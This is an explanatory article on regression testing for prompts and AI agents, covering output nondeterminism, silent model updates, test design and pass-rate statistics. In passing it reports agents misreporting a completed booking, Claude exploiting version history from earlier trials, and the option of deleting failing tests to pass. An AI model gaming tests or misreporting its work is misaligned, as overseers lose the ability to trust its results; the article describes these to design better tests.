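# Continuous Regression Testing of Prompts and AI Agents

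## What regression testing is, and what language models change about it

Regression testing means re-running old checks on software after every change to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. Software engineers call such a failure a regression. The practice is old, and much of its value lies in making sure that fixed bugs do not come back. Applications built on large language models, such as chatbots and coding assistants, need the same protection, but they cannot use the method unchanged because it relies on properties that ordinary programs have and language models mostly lack.

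An online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. A programmer finds that the code checks for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more", and corrects it. She then writes a test that calls the function with a total of 50 and checks that the delivery charge is zero. She runs the test on the old code to confirm that it fails, because a test that has never failed may not be checking anything, and then on the corrected code, where it passes. She commits the test to the project together with the fix. From then on, a server runs it with all the project's other tests whenever anyone proposes a change. Running automated checks on every proposed change before it joins the main version of the code is called continuous integration (CI). If a colleague rewrites the pricing code a year later and makes the same mistake,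 the test fails within minutes and blocks the change.

In this story, the function returns the same charge whenever it is called with the same total, and the shop's policy determines the correct charge. One failed test is therefore enough to show that the code has a fault. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, describe this as the traditional reading of a failed regression test and argue that language models require a different one.

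Tests of ordinary software sometimes pass and then fail on identical code because they depend on a slow network, the clock, or which of two processes finishes first. Programmers call these flaky tests and treat them as defects. They repair them or take them out of the CI run, since a team that gets used to re-running failed tests until they pass will soon overlook real failures too. This approach assumes that the variation is accidental and can be removed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares tests of AI agents to flaky tests, but in agent tests the variation comes from the model itself.

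### What can change

A language-model application consists of a model and a harness, meaning the software around the model. The harness supplies the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), offers the model tools such as a database search, decides how much of a long conversation the model gets to see, and fixes the settings. Where the model works in a loop, calling tools and acting on their results, model and harness together form an agent. A developer who tests an agent always tests the two in combination, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, points out. The application's behaviour can shift when any of the following changes:

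- the prompt, including its wording, its order and any examples in it
- the model version, whether the developer chooses a new one or the provider retires the old one
- the model or the serving equipment behind an unchanged name, when the provider updates it without notice
- the tools: their descriptions, the format of their results, the services behind them
- the documents that the application retrieves and places before the model
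- settings such as temperature, maximum length of reply or reasoning effort
- context handling, meaning how the harness trims, orders or summarises a long history

Some of these changes look trivial to the person making them. Ma and colleagues tried four prompts on five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, asking each model to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Moving the instruction from before the comment to after it lowered one model's accuracy from 68.8% to 51.8%. With their most detailed prompt, switching from an older model to its designated replacement lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 73.3%, and OpenAI had already scheduled the older model for withdrawal. Those models are no longer available, and the figures are weak evidence of how large such effects are today, but developers still can't assume that a prompt tuned for one model will work as well on the next.

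Silent updates are a particular problem because nothing in the developer's project records them. An ordinary software library has a version number, and a project moves to a new version when somebody decides to. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with hosted models, where the provider can change the model's weights, safety policies or serving infrastructure while the address that the application calls stays the same. The system prompt may change too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which altered prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X because of rogue employees or a bad update.

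It is hard for outsiders to tell how often this happens, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each endpoint is one model at one provider's address) and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its reply. They flagged a change only when these probabilities jumped far outside the endpoint's usual fluctuation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year of observation, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in probabilities need not mean worse answers. Two providers that replied to their questions declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

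### Why a drop in quality raises no error

Suppose the shop now has an agent that handles refunds. It has tools for checking a customer's identity, issuing a refund and sending a confirmation. Its system prompt requires it to check identity before every refund and to pass anything above 100 euros to a human. Customers complain that it asks too many questions, so a developer adds an instruction to keep conversations short. Most conversations get shorter, but in some of them the agent now issues the refund without checking identity. The refund tool receives a valid order number and a permitted amount, and returns a success status. The ticket closes, the average handling time goes down, and the server logs contain nothing unusual.

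A conventional program that reaches a forbidden state will often stop with an error. An agent can fail silently, as Huo and colleagues note, and an early bad decision may not have visible consequences until many steps later. Monitoring error rates therefore does little to catch this kind of decline. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures in AI systems, estimates that teams take between a day and several weeks to notice that a model's behaviour has drifted. Anthropic describes users reporting that the agent feels worse, while the developers have no way to check except by guessing.

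Comparing each reply with a stored correct reply would not close the gap, because the agent can explain a refund in many acceptable ways and the test would reject all but one. This is the oracle problem, the problem of deciding whether an observed behaviour is right. Ordinary software has it too, but there a tester can usually write down the expected output. Huo and colleagues argue that correctness for agents covers a distribution of outputs, and that a check has to allow legitimate variation and still detect real failures.

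### Why the same input gives different outputs

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each candidate token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. If two candidates score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 100%. At a setting of exactly zero, software picks the highest-scoring token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and in theory it is deterministic.

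Setting the temperature to zero does not stop a model's outputs from varying between test runs, and the setting is no longer always available. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that this model does not support the setting and that the service will ignore it. A developer who leaves a zero in the configuration may therefore not notice that it no longer has any effect.

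The reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 that this format can hold is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. A language model computes such sums with thousands of terms, and graphics processors (GPUs) split them up differently depending on the type of chip and how many requests they process together.

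That last factor is outside any single user's control. Providers group incoming requests into batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can receive a different answer depending on how many other people send requests at the same time. Horace He and others described this mechanism in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines. They name varying load as the primary reason why nearly all model endpoints are non-deterministic, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

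Most of these rounding differences have no effect, because the most probable token is usually far ahead of the next, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.6 million token positions and found that at about one in a hundred, the runner-up was at least nine-tenths as probable as the leader. Once a single token differs, the model generates every later token from a different text.

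How much this affects scores depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy varied most for a small reasoning model on a set of 30 competition problems, with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, report this as accuracy deviations of "up to 9%". That understates the variation, because twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17 points. But each problem in so small a set is worth more than three points, and on a set of 500 problems the same model's standard deviation was about one point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the 30 problems disappeared, which is good evidence that rounding was the cause.

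Cooper and colleagues counted differences in the output text rather than in scores. Across three types of GPU, 31% to 100% of problems produced different texts on at least one pair of chips. When the GPU type stayed the same and only the make-up of the batches varied, 6% to 25% of the compared runs differed in ten of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and none differed in the other two. Different texts often lead to the same answer, so these percentages are not failure rates, but they do rule out any test that requires an identical reply.

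Longer replies are more likely to diverge. If each token has a small chance $p$ of flipping, the chance that a reply of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere is $1-(1-p)^L$, a formula that Cooper and colleagues use in their predictions. With a chance of one in ten thousand per token, a reply of 200 tokens diverges 2% of the time and one of 5,000 tokens 39% of the time. Agents produce long records because they may work through dozens of steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each in two harnesses, on the 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, and a temperature of zero did not narrow the spread. At temperature zero, one agent solved anywhere from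 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks.

Their worked example comes from a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero, with nothing changed between them, produced identical output for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run went straight to one file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched more widely, found the right place and succeeded.

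Finally, an agent's tools read data that can change between test runs, such as stock levels, search results and the status of a customer's order. The date can also affect results. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one of their models wrote the current date into the system prompt, so experiments that ran past midnight unintentionally compared different inputs. In some cases, this alone raised the share of differing outputs by more than 37 percentage points, until they held the date constant.

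### The vocabulary of evaluation

Developers who test such systems share a few terms, though usage differs a little between companies. A test case is one input or task with stated conditions for success. For the refund agent, it might be a customer asking for 60 euros back, where the agent must check the customer's identity before issuing the refund and the refund must appear in the shop's database. A trial is one run of the application on one test case, and because outputs vary, a test case often needs several. The grader is the code, person or second language model that decides whether a trial passed. It often uses the trace, which is the full record of messages, tool calls, results and final output, because the final message alone is weak evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. A suite is a collection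 of test cases that developers run together, normally to compare a changed version with a baseline, the version before the change. A gate is a rule that blocks a change from being merged or released when the results fall short.

When outputs vary, a regression is a behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is unacceptable, or acceptable less often, after it. Most of the difficulty comes from behaviour that becomes acceptable less often. If the refund agent used to check identity in 99 conversations out of 100 and now does so in 90, it has clearly got worse, but a single trial will still pass nine times in ten. It is just as easy to mistake a harmless change for a regression. If a suite has fifty test cases that each pass 98% of the time, independently of the others, a gate that requires all of them to pass will block almost two out of three harmless changes.

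Practitioners and researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Some turn every failure that anyone finds into a permanent test, as in ordinary software. Others measure quality as a pass rate over groups of cases instead of relying on a single verdict. A third group holds that no prepared suite resembles actual use closely enough, and that only observing the application in operation shows whether its quality has fallen.

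## The first view: every failure found should become a permanent test

Many teams start without automated tests. When a customer complains, a developer reproduces the problem by hand, adds a sentence to the prompt, tries a few examples and releases the change. Anthropic's January 2026 guide says that teams working this way fix one failure and create another. Google Cloud compares the habit to whack-a-mole. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes the developer wondering "did I just break ten others?" after each fix.

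The proposed remedy, which programmers already use, is to write a permanent automated test for each failure and require every later change to pass it. Over time, the test suite becomes a record of every failure found.

Anthropic thinks that teams put this off because they believe they need hundreds of test cases. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple ones drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which show up even in small samples. In a suite of 40 cases, a change that lifts the pass rate from 50% to 80% means 12 more cases pass, which is hard to attribute to chance. The argument weakens as the agent improves, since a drop from 95% to 92.5% is a single case, and Anthropic accepts that mature agents may need larger and harder suites. It also argues that waiting makes the work harder, because early on a team can turn product requirements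 directly into test cases, but later it has to infer those requirements from a running system.

The evidence for this advice comes from experience. Anthropic cites its coding agent, Claude Code, whose developers first relied on feedback from staff and users, then added tests for narrow matters such as concision, and later for habits such as over-engineering. Anthropic doesn't compare teams that test with teams that don't. Apache Magpie, an open-source project with no testing product to sell, gives similar advice. It provides agents with instructions for jobs such as sorting bug reports, and its testing guide, *Eval-driven development*, tells contributors to add a test case for a bug before they fix it. The project won't release a set of instructions without a test suite, but running the cases against a live model before a release is optional.

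### From a failure to a test

The refund agent, for example, began to skip identity checks after a developer told it to keep conversations short. To turn this failure into a test, she starts by saving the trace of a conversation in which the agent paid out 60 euros without a check, along with the versions of the prompt, model and tools and the state of the order at the time. Monitoring products can turn a saved trace into a test case in one step, as Langfuse's *LLM regression testing* explains for its own product. Sending the same message again may not reproduce the failure, because the data behind the tools has changed, so *Chronicle* (2026) proposes replaying parts of the saved trace.

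She then reruns the case on the version that failed, say 50 times. If the agent skips the check in five trials, the estimated failure rate is 10%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anything from 3% to 22%. If it never skips the check, the fault may just be rare. A fault that occurs in 1% of trials has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50.

To find the cause, she changes one thing at a time. She reruns the case with the previous prompt to see whether the new sentence is responsible, and with the previous model to see whether the model change is. The trace shows whether a tool returned something wrong. Melnyk and Dai tested a travel-planning agent that seemed to ignore customers who changed their minds halfway through a conversation. In three of the four failures, the agent had stored the new dates or hotel correctly but repeated the old ones in its final message,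 so the instructions needed fixing, not the storage code. For the refund agent, the fix may belong in the code. The developer could block the refund tool from running until the identity check has succeeded in the same conversation, which protects the shop whatever the model does. She still needs the agent-level test, because an agent that keeps making blocked refund calls doesn't help the customer.

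The next step is to write the requirement that the test will check. By Anthropic's standard, two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a trial passed. For example, "The identity check succeeds before the agent calls the refund tool, and the database then holds one refund of 60 euros for this order" meets this standard, while "The agent handles refunds securely" is too vague. The task must also state everything the grader will check. Anthropic mentions an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, in which a task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests looked in one particular place. When an input is ambiguous, requiring a single right answer would be arbitrary. Apache Magpie gives the example of the bug report "My script stopped working after the upgrade", which might describe a bug or need more information.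 Its test accepts either label but requires the agent to mark its confidence as low.

She should choose the simplest grader that can decide whether a test passes. Code is fast, cheap and produces the same result every time, so Anthropic recommends it wherever possible and a judge model only where the wording of a reply matters. Apache Magpie compares fields containing labels, numbers and yes-or-no decisions exactly, and uses a judge model for explanations. Anthropic also warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author did not foresee. The identity check is a fair exception because the rule being tested is the order of the steps.

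Before trusting the test, the developer writes a reference solution, a known good result that passes every grader. This shows that the case is solvable and that she has set up the graders correctly. Without one, she could mistake a broken test for a weak agent. Anthropic has found that when the strongest models fail a case in every one of many trials, the fault is usually in the task or the grader.

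The grader must also reject the original failure. She can check this by running the grader on the saved trace, without calling the model. Skipping this step is risky when a language model writes the tests, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found for ordinary software. The researchers planted 60,780 faults in 145 past code changes and had language models write regression tests for the faulty versions. For 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, the generated tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct, so repairing the fault would have made them fail.

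### How many passes confirm a fix

For ordinary code, one pass after the fix settles the matter. The refund agent passed nine times in ten before anyone touched it. If the fix did nothing, each trial still passes with probability 0.9, and $n$ trials in a row all pass with probability $0.9^n$. For five trials this is 59%. For 28 it is 5.2% and for 29 it is 4.7%, so 29 consecutive passes are the fewest that rule out a failure rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence. For a failure rate $f$ the number is

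$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

which is roughly $3/f$ when $f$ is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Consecutive passes required |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

All 29 trials must pass. A developer who wants to allow for one failure needs 46 trials, and she has to decide on that before she starts. Even 29 passes don't show that the fault is gone, because a fix that only halved the failure rate to 5% would pass all 29 trials 23% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but files or cached data left over from one trial can affect later ones in the same way. This is one reason Anthropic advises starting each trial from a clean environment.

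The travel-planning agent shows how easily a fix can seem better supported than it is. Melnyk and Dai added three sentences telling the agent to check its final reply against the customer's latest request. On 25 simulated conversations, the share of ignored revisions fell from 21% to 5%. Four failures at 21% imply that only about 19 conversations counted, so failures fell from four to one. If the true rate had stayed at 21%, there would still have been about a 7% chance of seeing one failure or none. The fix probably worked, but another 15 or 20 conversations would have made the evidence much stronger.

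### The opposite case

A developer who tests only that the agent checks identity may end up with an agent that passes every test but demands identification from someone asking about opening hours. Anthropic ran into this problem while building web search for its chatbot. The team wanted the model to search when asked about the weather, for example, but to answer from memory when asked who founded Apple. It wrote tests for both kinds of question, and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompt and the tests to get the balance right.

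*Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills* applies the same idea to a skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads only when a task calls for it. The skill helps with code that uses Google's Gemini models. One of its tests asks for a bar chart from a spreadsheet file and passes only if the agent does not use the skill. This guards against a description so broad that the agent could use the skill for every programming task. Apache Magpie gives another reason for pairing cases. If every case in a suite expects the answer "low confidence", an agent that always gives that answer will pass them all.

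For the refund agent, two opposite cases would be enough to start with: a customer who only wants to know when a parcel will arrive, and a customer who proved her identity earlier in the conversation. The agent should not ask either customer for identification.

### When the tests run

The developer commits the new cases to the project together with the fix. The next decision is which events should start a run. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) writes about clinical research software, where a wrong answer can have legal consequences. Zhou recommends running a fixed suite of core tasks and past failures whenever the model or provider, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. Zhou also adds to the suite any attack prompt that has tricked the assistant into breaking its rules.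 Langfuse also lists changes to tool descriptions as a trigger.

The suite also needs to run on a schedule, because runs triggered by a list of events can miss changes that the provider makes silently. Whether a failure should block a change or only produce a warning depends on the grader. Langfuse advises blocking changes that fail code-based checks, and using judge models only for warnings until their results have been stable for a while.

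### A published example

Anthropic's published training material for Claude Code includes a complete test of this kind, set at an insurer whose customer portal shows the status of claims. The project's CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code reads at the start of every session, forbids writing the contents of requests or responses to the claims service's logs because they can include personal data. The test, "status-no-pii-in-logs", checks whether the agent follows this rule (PII stands for personally identifiable information).

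The team built the test from a real task, a change that had added debug logging to the claim status page. The test file names the last commit before that change, 9d04e7a, so every run begins with the code as it stood then. It also holds the request to the agent, which is to add logging so that staff on call can see "which claim was asked for and what we returned". Taken literally, this invites the agent to log the whole response. Five checks decide the verdict, all of them code:

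1. The project's own tests pass.
2. The code meets the project's style rules.
3. The agent has not removed a line from any existing test.
4. The company's policy script finds no field tagged as personal data in the logging code.
5. A script written for this test finds no response body in the logs.

The third check closes off an easy way to satisfy the first, which is to delete a test that fails.

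A CI job runs the suite every night and on any pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) that changes CLAUDE.md, the rest of the agent's configuration or the tests. For each test, the job creates a scratch copy of the old code, deletes the folder of tests from it and adds the configuration under review. The agent then works on the old code under the new instructions. The job deletes the tests so that the agent cannot read them and write code to fit them. Anthropic found a similar problem in some internal tests, where Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials.

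Now somebody opens a pull request that shortens CLAUDE.md to under a page and deletes the line about requests and responses. The line looks redundant because other safeguards already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. The suite runs because the pull request changes CLAUDE.md, and this time the agent logs the entire response. The policy script passes because none of the three fields in the response is tagged. But one of them is free text, and in the test data it reads "Call A. Customer on 555 0100". The fifth check fails, and the job reports that four of five checks passed and prints the offending log line. The reviewer restores the deleted instruction before merging.

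This invented scenario shows how the mechanism works, but not how often it succeeds. The job runs each test once per pull request. If deleting the line made the agent log the whole response in only half its attempts, the job would miss half of such deletions. The nightly run would probably expose the fault within a few days, but the change would already be in use by then. Anthropic's script also requires every test to pass, though the accompanying text allows a lower threshold for a suite of 20 to 50 tests.

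### Capability tests and regression tests

A team also writes tests for things its agent cannot yet do. Anthropic calls these capability tests and contrasts them with regression tests, which cover what the agent already does well. A capability suite should start with a low pass rate, because it is meant to give developers something to improve, while a regression suite should pass nearly always, so that any drop signals a problem. The video-editing company Descript, one of Anthropic's examples, runs the two suites separately.

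Keeping the capability and regression suites separate matters mostly for the merge gate. Suppose the refund agent correctly handles orders that combine a discount code with a partial return in 30% of trials. This case will fail on most runs whatever a developer changes, so it would block most merges if it were part of the gate. It can stay in the capability suite, where failures don't block merges. When a better prompt or a new model raises the pass rate to 98%, the team moves the case to the regression suite, which runs on every change. Anthropic calls this graduating, and says the question behind the test changes from "Can we do this at all?" to "Can we still do this reliably?" A suite made up mainly of graduated cases can no longer show improvement, so developers have to keep adding harder ones.

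A test made from a past failure usually goes straight into the regression suite, because the developer commits it with a fix that makes it pass. If nobody knows how to fix the failure, the test can be kept with the capability tests until it passes. A later model may pass it without further work, and the team will find out the first time they run those tests on that model.

### Why a prompt fix can break something else

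The online shop's correction to its delivery charge changed the result only for orders of exactly 50 euros. CI systems for ordinary software take advantage of such limited effects by finding the tests that exercise the changed code and running those first, or only those. The effects of a change to a system prompt can't be confined in this way, because the model reads the whole prompt before every reply and each word can shift the probabilities of everything it writes afterwards. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that one can't tell directly from a change to an agent which test questions it will affect. It is therefore safest to run the whole suite.

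*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) measured how much damage a fix can do. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions under three lines of instructions and got 143 right. The study then showed the model one of its failures, with the correct answer, and asked it to revise the instructions in general terms. Of 27 usable revisions, 14 repaired the failure shown, but only four raised overall accuracy. On average, a revision repaired 28% of the 37 failures and broke 31% of the 143 correct answers, which lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

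More than half of the broken answers failed because they ran into the length limit or gave the answer in a format the grader did not accept. A line in the original instructions told the model to keep its reasoning short and to finish with the answer in a set format, but most revisions altered or dropped it. In a later experiment, the software added the line itself, where the model could not edit it, and revisions broke only 5% to 7% of correct answers. A developer who adds one careful sentence for a stronger model will do less harm than a small model that rewrites everything, so the 31% rate does not apply to ordinary prompt edits. The format finding is more useful in practice because any developer can keep length and format rules out of the text that people edit to fix other things.

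Even careful additions cause problems as they accumulate. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as a word limit, a required closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
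|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is inevitable, because more rules mean more chances to break one. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as each of 10, and independently of the others, it would have written a perfect essay $0.938^4$ of the time, or 77%, but it actually did so 24% of the time. The rules Eliav added were also simpler on average than the ones already there, so adding rules made the model worse at following each of them. Few real prompts contain 80 rules that all apply to the same reply, and breaking one is often harmless, but the decline still matters to anyone who fixes failures by adding sentences to a prompt.

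It is hard to predict which behaviour will suffer. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met 98.7% of requirements when each was given alone in the prompt, while GPT-4o met 85.0% when 19 were given together. Some requirements clearly conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while obeying other formatting rules. Compliance with others fell sharply for no visible reason, as when GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that the average conflict between pairs of instructions grows with the number of instructions, and attributes part of the decline in compliance to this conflict. An instruction can also interfere with the task itself. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an experiment in which a requirement on the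 form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), however, varied the length of a coding agent's instruction file from 25 to 500 lines and found no detectable difference in how often the agent followed one target instruction. That instruction was deliberately trivial, and most lines of such a file have no bearing on any given task, whereas Eliav's rules all applied to the same essay. The two results are compatible if adherence falls as the number of demands on a single reply grows, regardless of the file's length.

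A written instruction is weak evidence that an agent will follow it. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the instruction files of 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that coding agents had made to those projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they almost never followed. Someone who adds an instruction without testing it cannot know which group it belongs to.

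Tests also make it safer to delete lines from a prompt. Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to decide which requirements a prompt should state. This raised average compliance by 3.8% while shortening the prompts by more than 40%, because the model already met many of the requirements unprompted. The insurer's deleted line shows the danger of choosing what to cut by judgement alone. Behaviour that the prompt no longer mentions especially needs a test, because Yang and colleagues found that unstated requirements were about twice as likely as stated ones to deteriorate when the model or prompt changed.

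However, a passing test for one past failure is weak evidence that similar failures have been fixed. In He's first experiment, the revisions repaired the question shown 52% of the time, against 27% for the model's other failures. Failures of the same type as the one shown did only 3.6 percentage points better than unrelated ones, a difference well within chance. When He had planted faulty rules that caused many failures at once, questions of the same type improved by 21 points more than the rest. A developer who has found a shared cause can therefore expect a fix to carry over to similar inputs, but one who has only made the saved conversation pass needs to test more cases of the same kind to find out whether it does.

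## The second view: quality is a pass rate over groups of cases

On the second view, when an application's outputs vary, developers should normally score cases of the same kind together. Each test covers a slice, a group of cases that share a meaning or a type of behaviour, and fails when the slice's pass rate falls too far below the baseline's. A slice's pass rate depends less on luck than a single case's result, and it shows which behaviour got worse, unlike the overall score.

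Requiring every case to pass, as in the earlier example of fifty cases, works badly even for a good agent. If each of the 50 cases passes 95% of the time, again independently, all of them pass in only $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, of runs, even without a regression. At 99% each, they all pass in 60.5% of runs. To let through 95% of harmless changes, each case would have to pass about 99.9% of the time. The problem gets worse as a team adds a case for every failure it finds. With 200 cases at 99% each, the suite passes in only 13% of runs.

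Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how well a single trial detects a decline. They put 900 benchmark questions to three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and compared the models in pairs. They counted a decline as reliable only if a question's pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant, and they found 202 such declines. They then picked one trial at random for each question and model, since a simple gate would have only that one result. These single trials went from pass to fail in only 87 of the 202 declines. They also went from pass to fail 88 times where there was no reliable decline, including eight times on questions that had reliably improved. Only about half of the changes from pass to fail therefore reflected a reliable decline.

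### The toxicity study

The argument for slices goes back to Ma and colleagues' toxicity experiment on five GPT-3.5 models, all now retired. The two datasets were 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform, 41 of them toxic, and 174 GitHub discussions, 74 of them toxic. The four prompts were a plain instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a longer one explaining what counts as toxic, and the plain one with two labelled examples. The five models allow ten updates from an older model to a newer one, which makes 80 comparisons across the four prompts and two datasets.

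Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons (58.8%), and in most of these it fell by more than five points. Across all updates, 10.9% of predictions changed from right to wrong. At that rate, about 22 of 200 single-case tests would fail after a model update, and Ma and colleagues consider it intractable to treat each failure as a regression. When accuracy rose, the update still broke at least one correct prediction 87.9% of the time. A single broken prediction among hundreds is enough to count here, so the 10.9% figure is more informative.

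To estimate the models' confidence, the researchers ran each text 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of regressions, the model had given the same label all 20 times, so a developer can't find the fragile cases just by looking for those where the label varies between runs.

The regressions were concentrated in certain slices. In the GitHub dataset, 90% of them occurred in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data. Attacks on code made up 21.6% of the toxic discussions but accounted for 33.3% of the regressions. Discussions about politics and severe toxicity were also over-represented. These narrower slices contained only 16 to 40 discussions, so the evidence for them is weaker than for toxic discussions as a whole.

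An overall score can also hide complete failure on a rare kind of case. In the Civil Comments data, 959 of the 1,000 comments were harmless, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have been right 95.9% of the time. The best of the study's 20 combinations of model and prompt reached only 93.8%. Yet the program would score zero on a slice containing only the toxic comments.

The best prompt also changed with the model. On Civil Comments, the detailed instruction worked best for the four older models, but on the newest one the prompt with two examples beat it by 8.7 points. This can happen because an update can help some prompts and hurt others, as more than half of the updates did. Between the March and June 2023 versions of one model, accuracy with the plain instruction fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while accuracy with the two examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%.

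A likely explanation is that a prompt states only part of what the developer wants, and the model fills in the rest with defaults that differ between versions. Yang and colleagues saw this in two versions of GPT-4o released three months apart. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the newer version was 48% less likely to produce it. Ma and colleagues recommend keeping old versions of prompts, because an old version may work better with the next model.

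### What an overall score hides

When a slice gets worse, the overall score falls by the slice's drop multiplied by its share of the cases. If 10 of the refund agent's 200 test cases cover identity checks and half of those begin to fail, the slice's score drops by 50 percentage points and the overall score by 2.5.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) demonstrated this in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* on a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. They deliberately broke one component at a time and re-ran 238 test cases. In six of their seven experiments, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the pass rate of the broken component's slice fell by 25 to 91 points. The seventh fault was in a component that many others depend on, and it lowered the overall rate by 26 points. Each slice was written to test one component, so the broken component's slice was almost bound to fall.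 The other slices mostly did not change, which is more informative because it meant the results indicated which component was broken. These tests check the code around the model without calling the model, so random variation did not affect the results.

The gate for this agent blocks any change that lowers the pass rate of any slice. It reports a slice with no test cases as uncovered instead of giving it 100%. Four of the 23 slices were uncovered, including the one for choosing the right tool. An overall score of 100% would have hidden this.

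Improvements and regressions can also cancel out. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used one model to rewrite prompts for another and tested the results on 49 questions about the legal concept of hearsay. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the rewritten prompt fixed seven answers and broke six, a net gain of one. For GPT-4o-mini, it fixed eight and broke nine. Mitra and Mahmud ran each prompt only once on these questions, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

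Chance is much less likely to explain the results of Xu and Wu, who ran every question 50 times. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score on all three of their benchmarks, by 1.9 to 7.3 points, yet results got reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions. They chose benchmarks on which the models often gave mixed results, so a suite of cases that nearly always pass would probably show fewer changes.

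Their results also show how a finer breakdown helps with diagnosis. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 points under grading that ignored small differences in format. Almost all of the decline was therefore in formatting, which matters a great deal to a program that has to parse the reply but much less to a person reading it.

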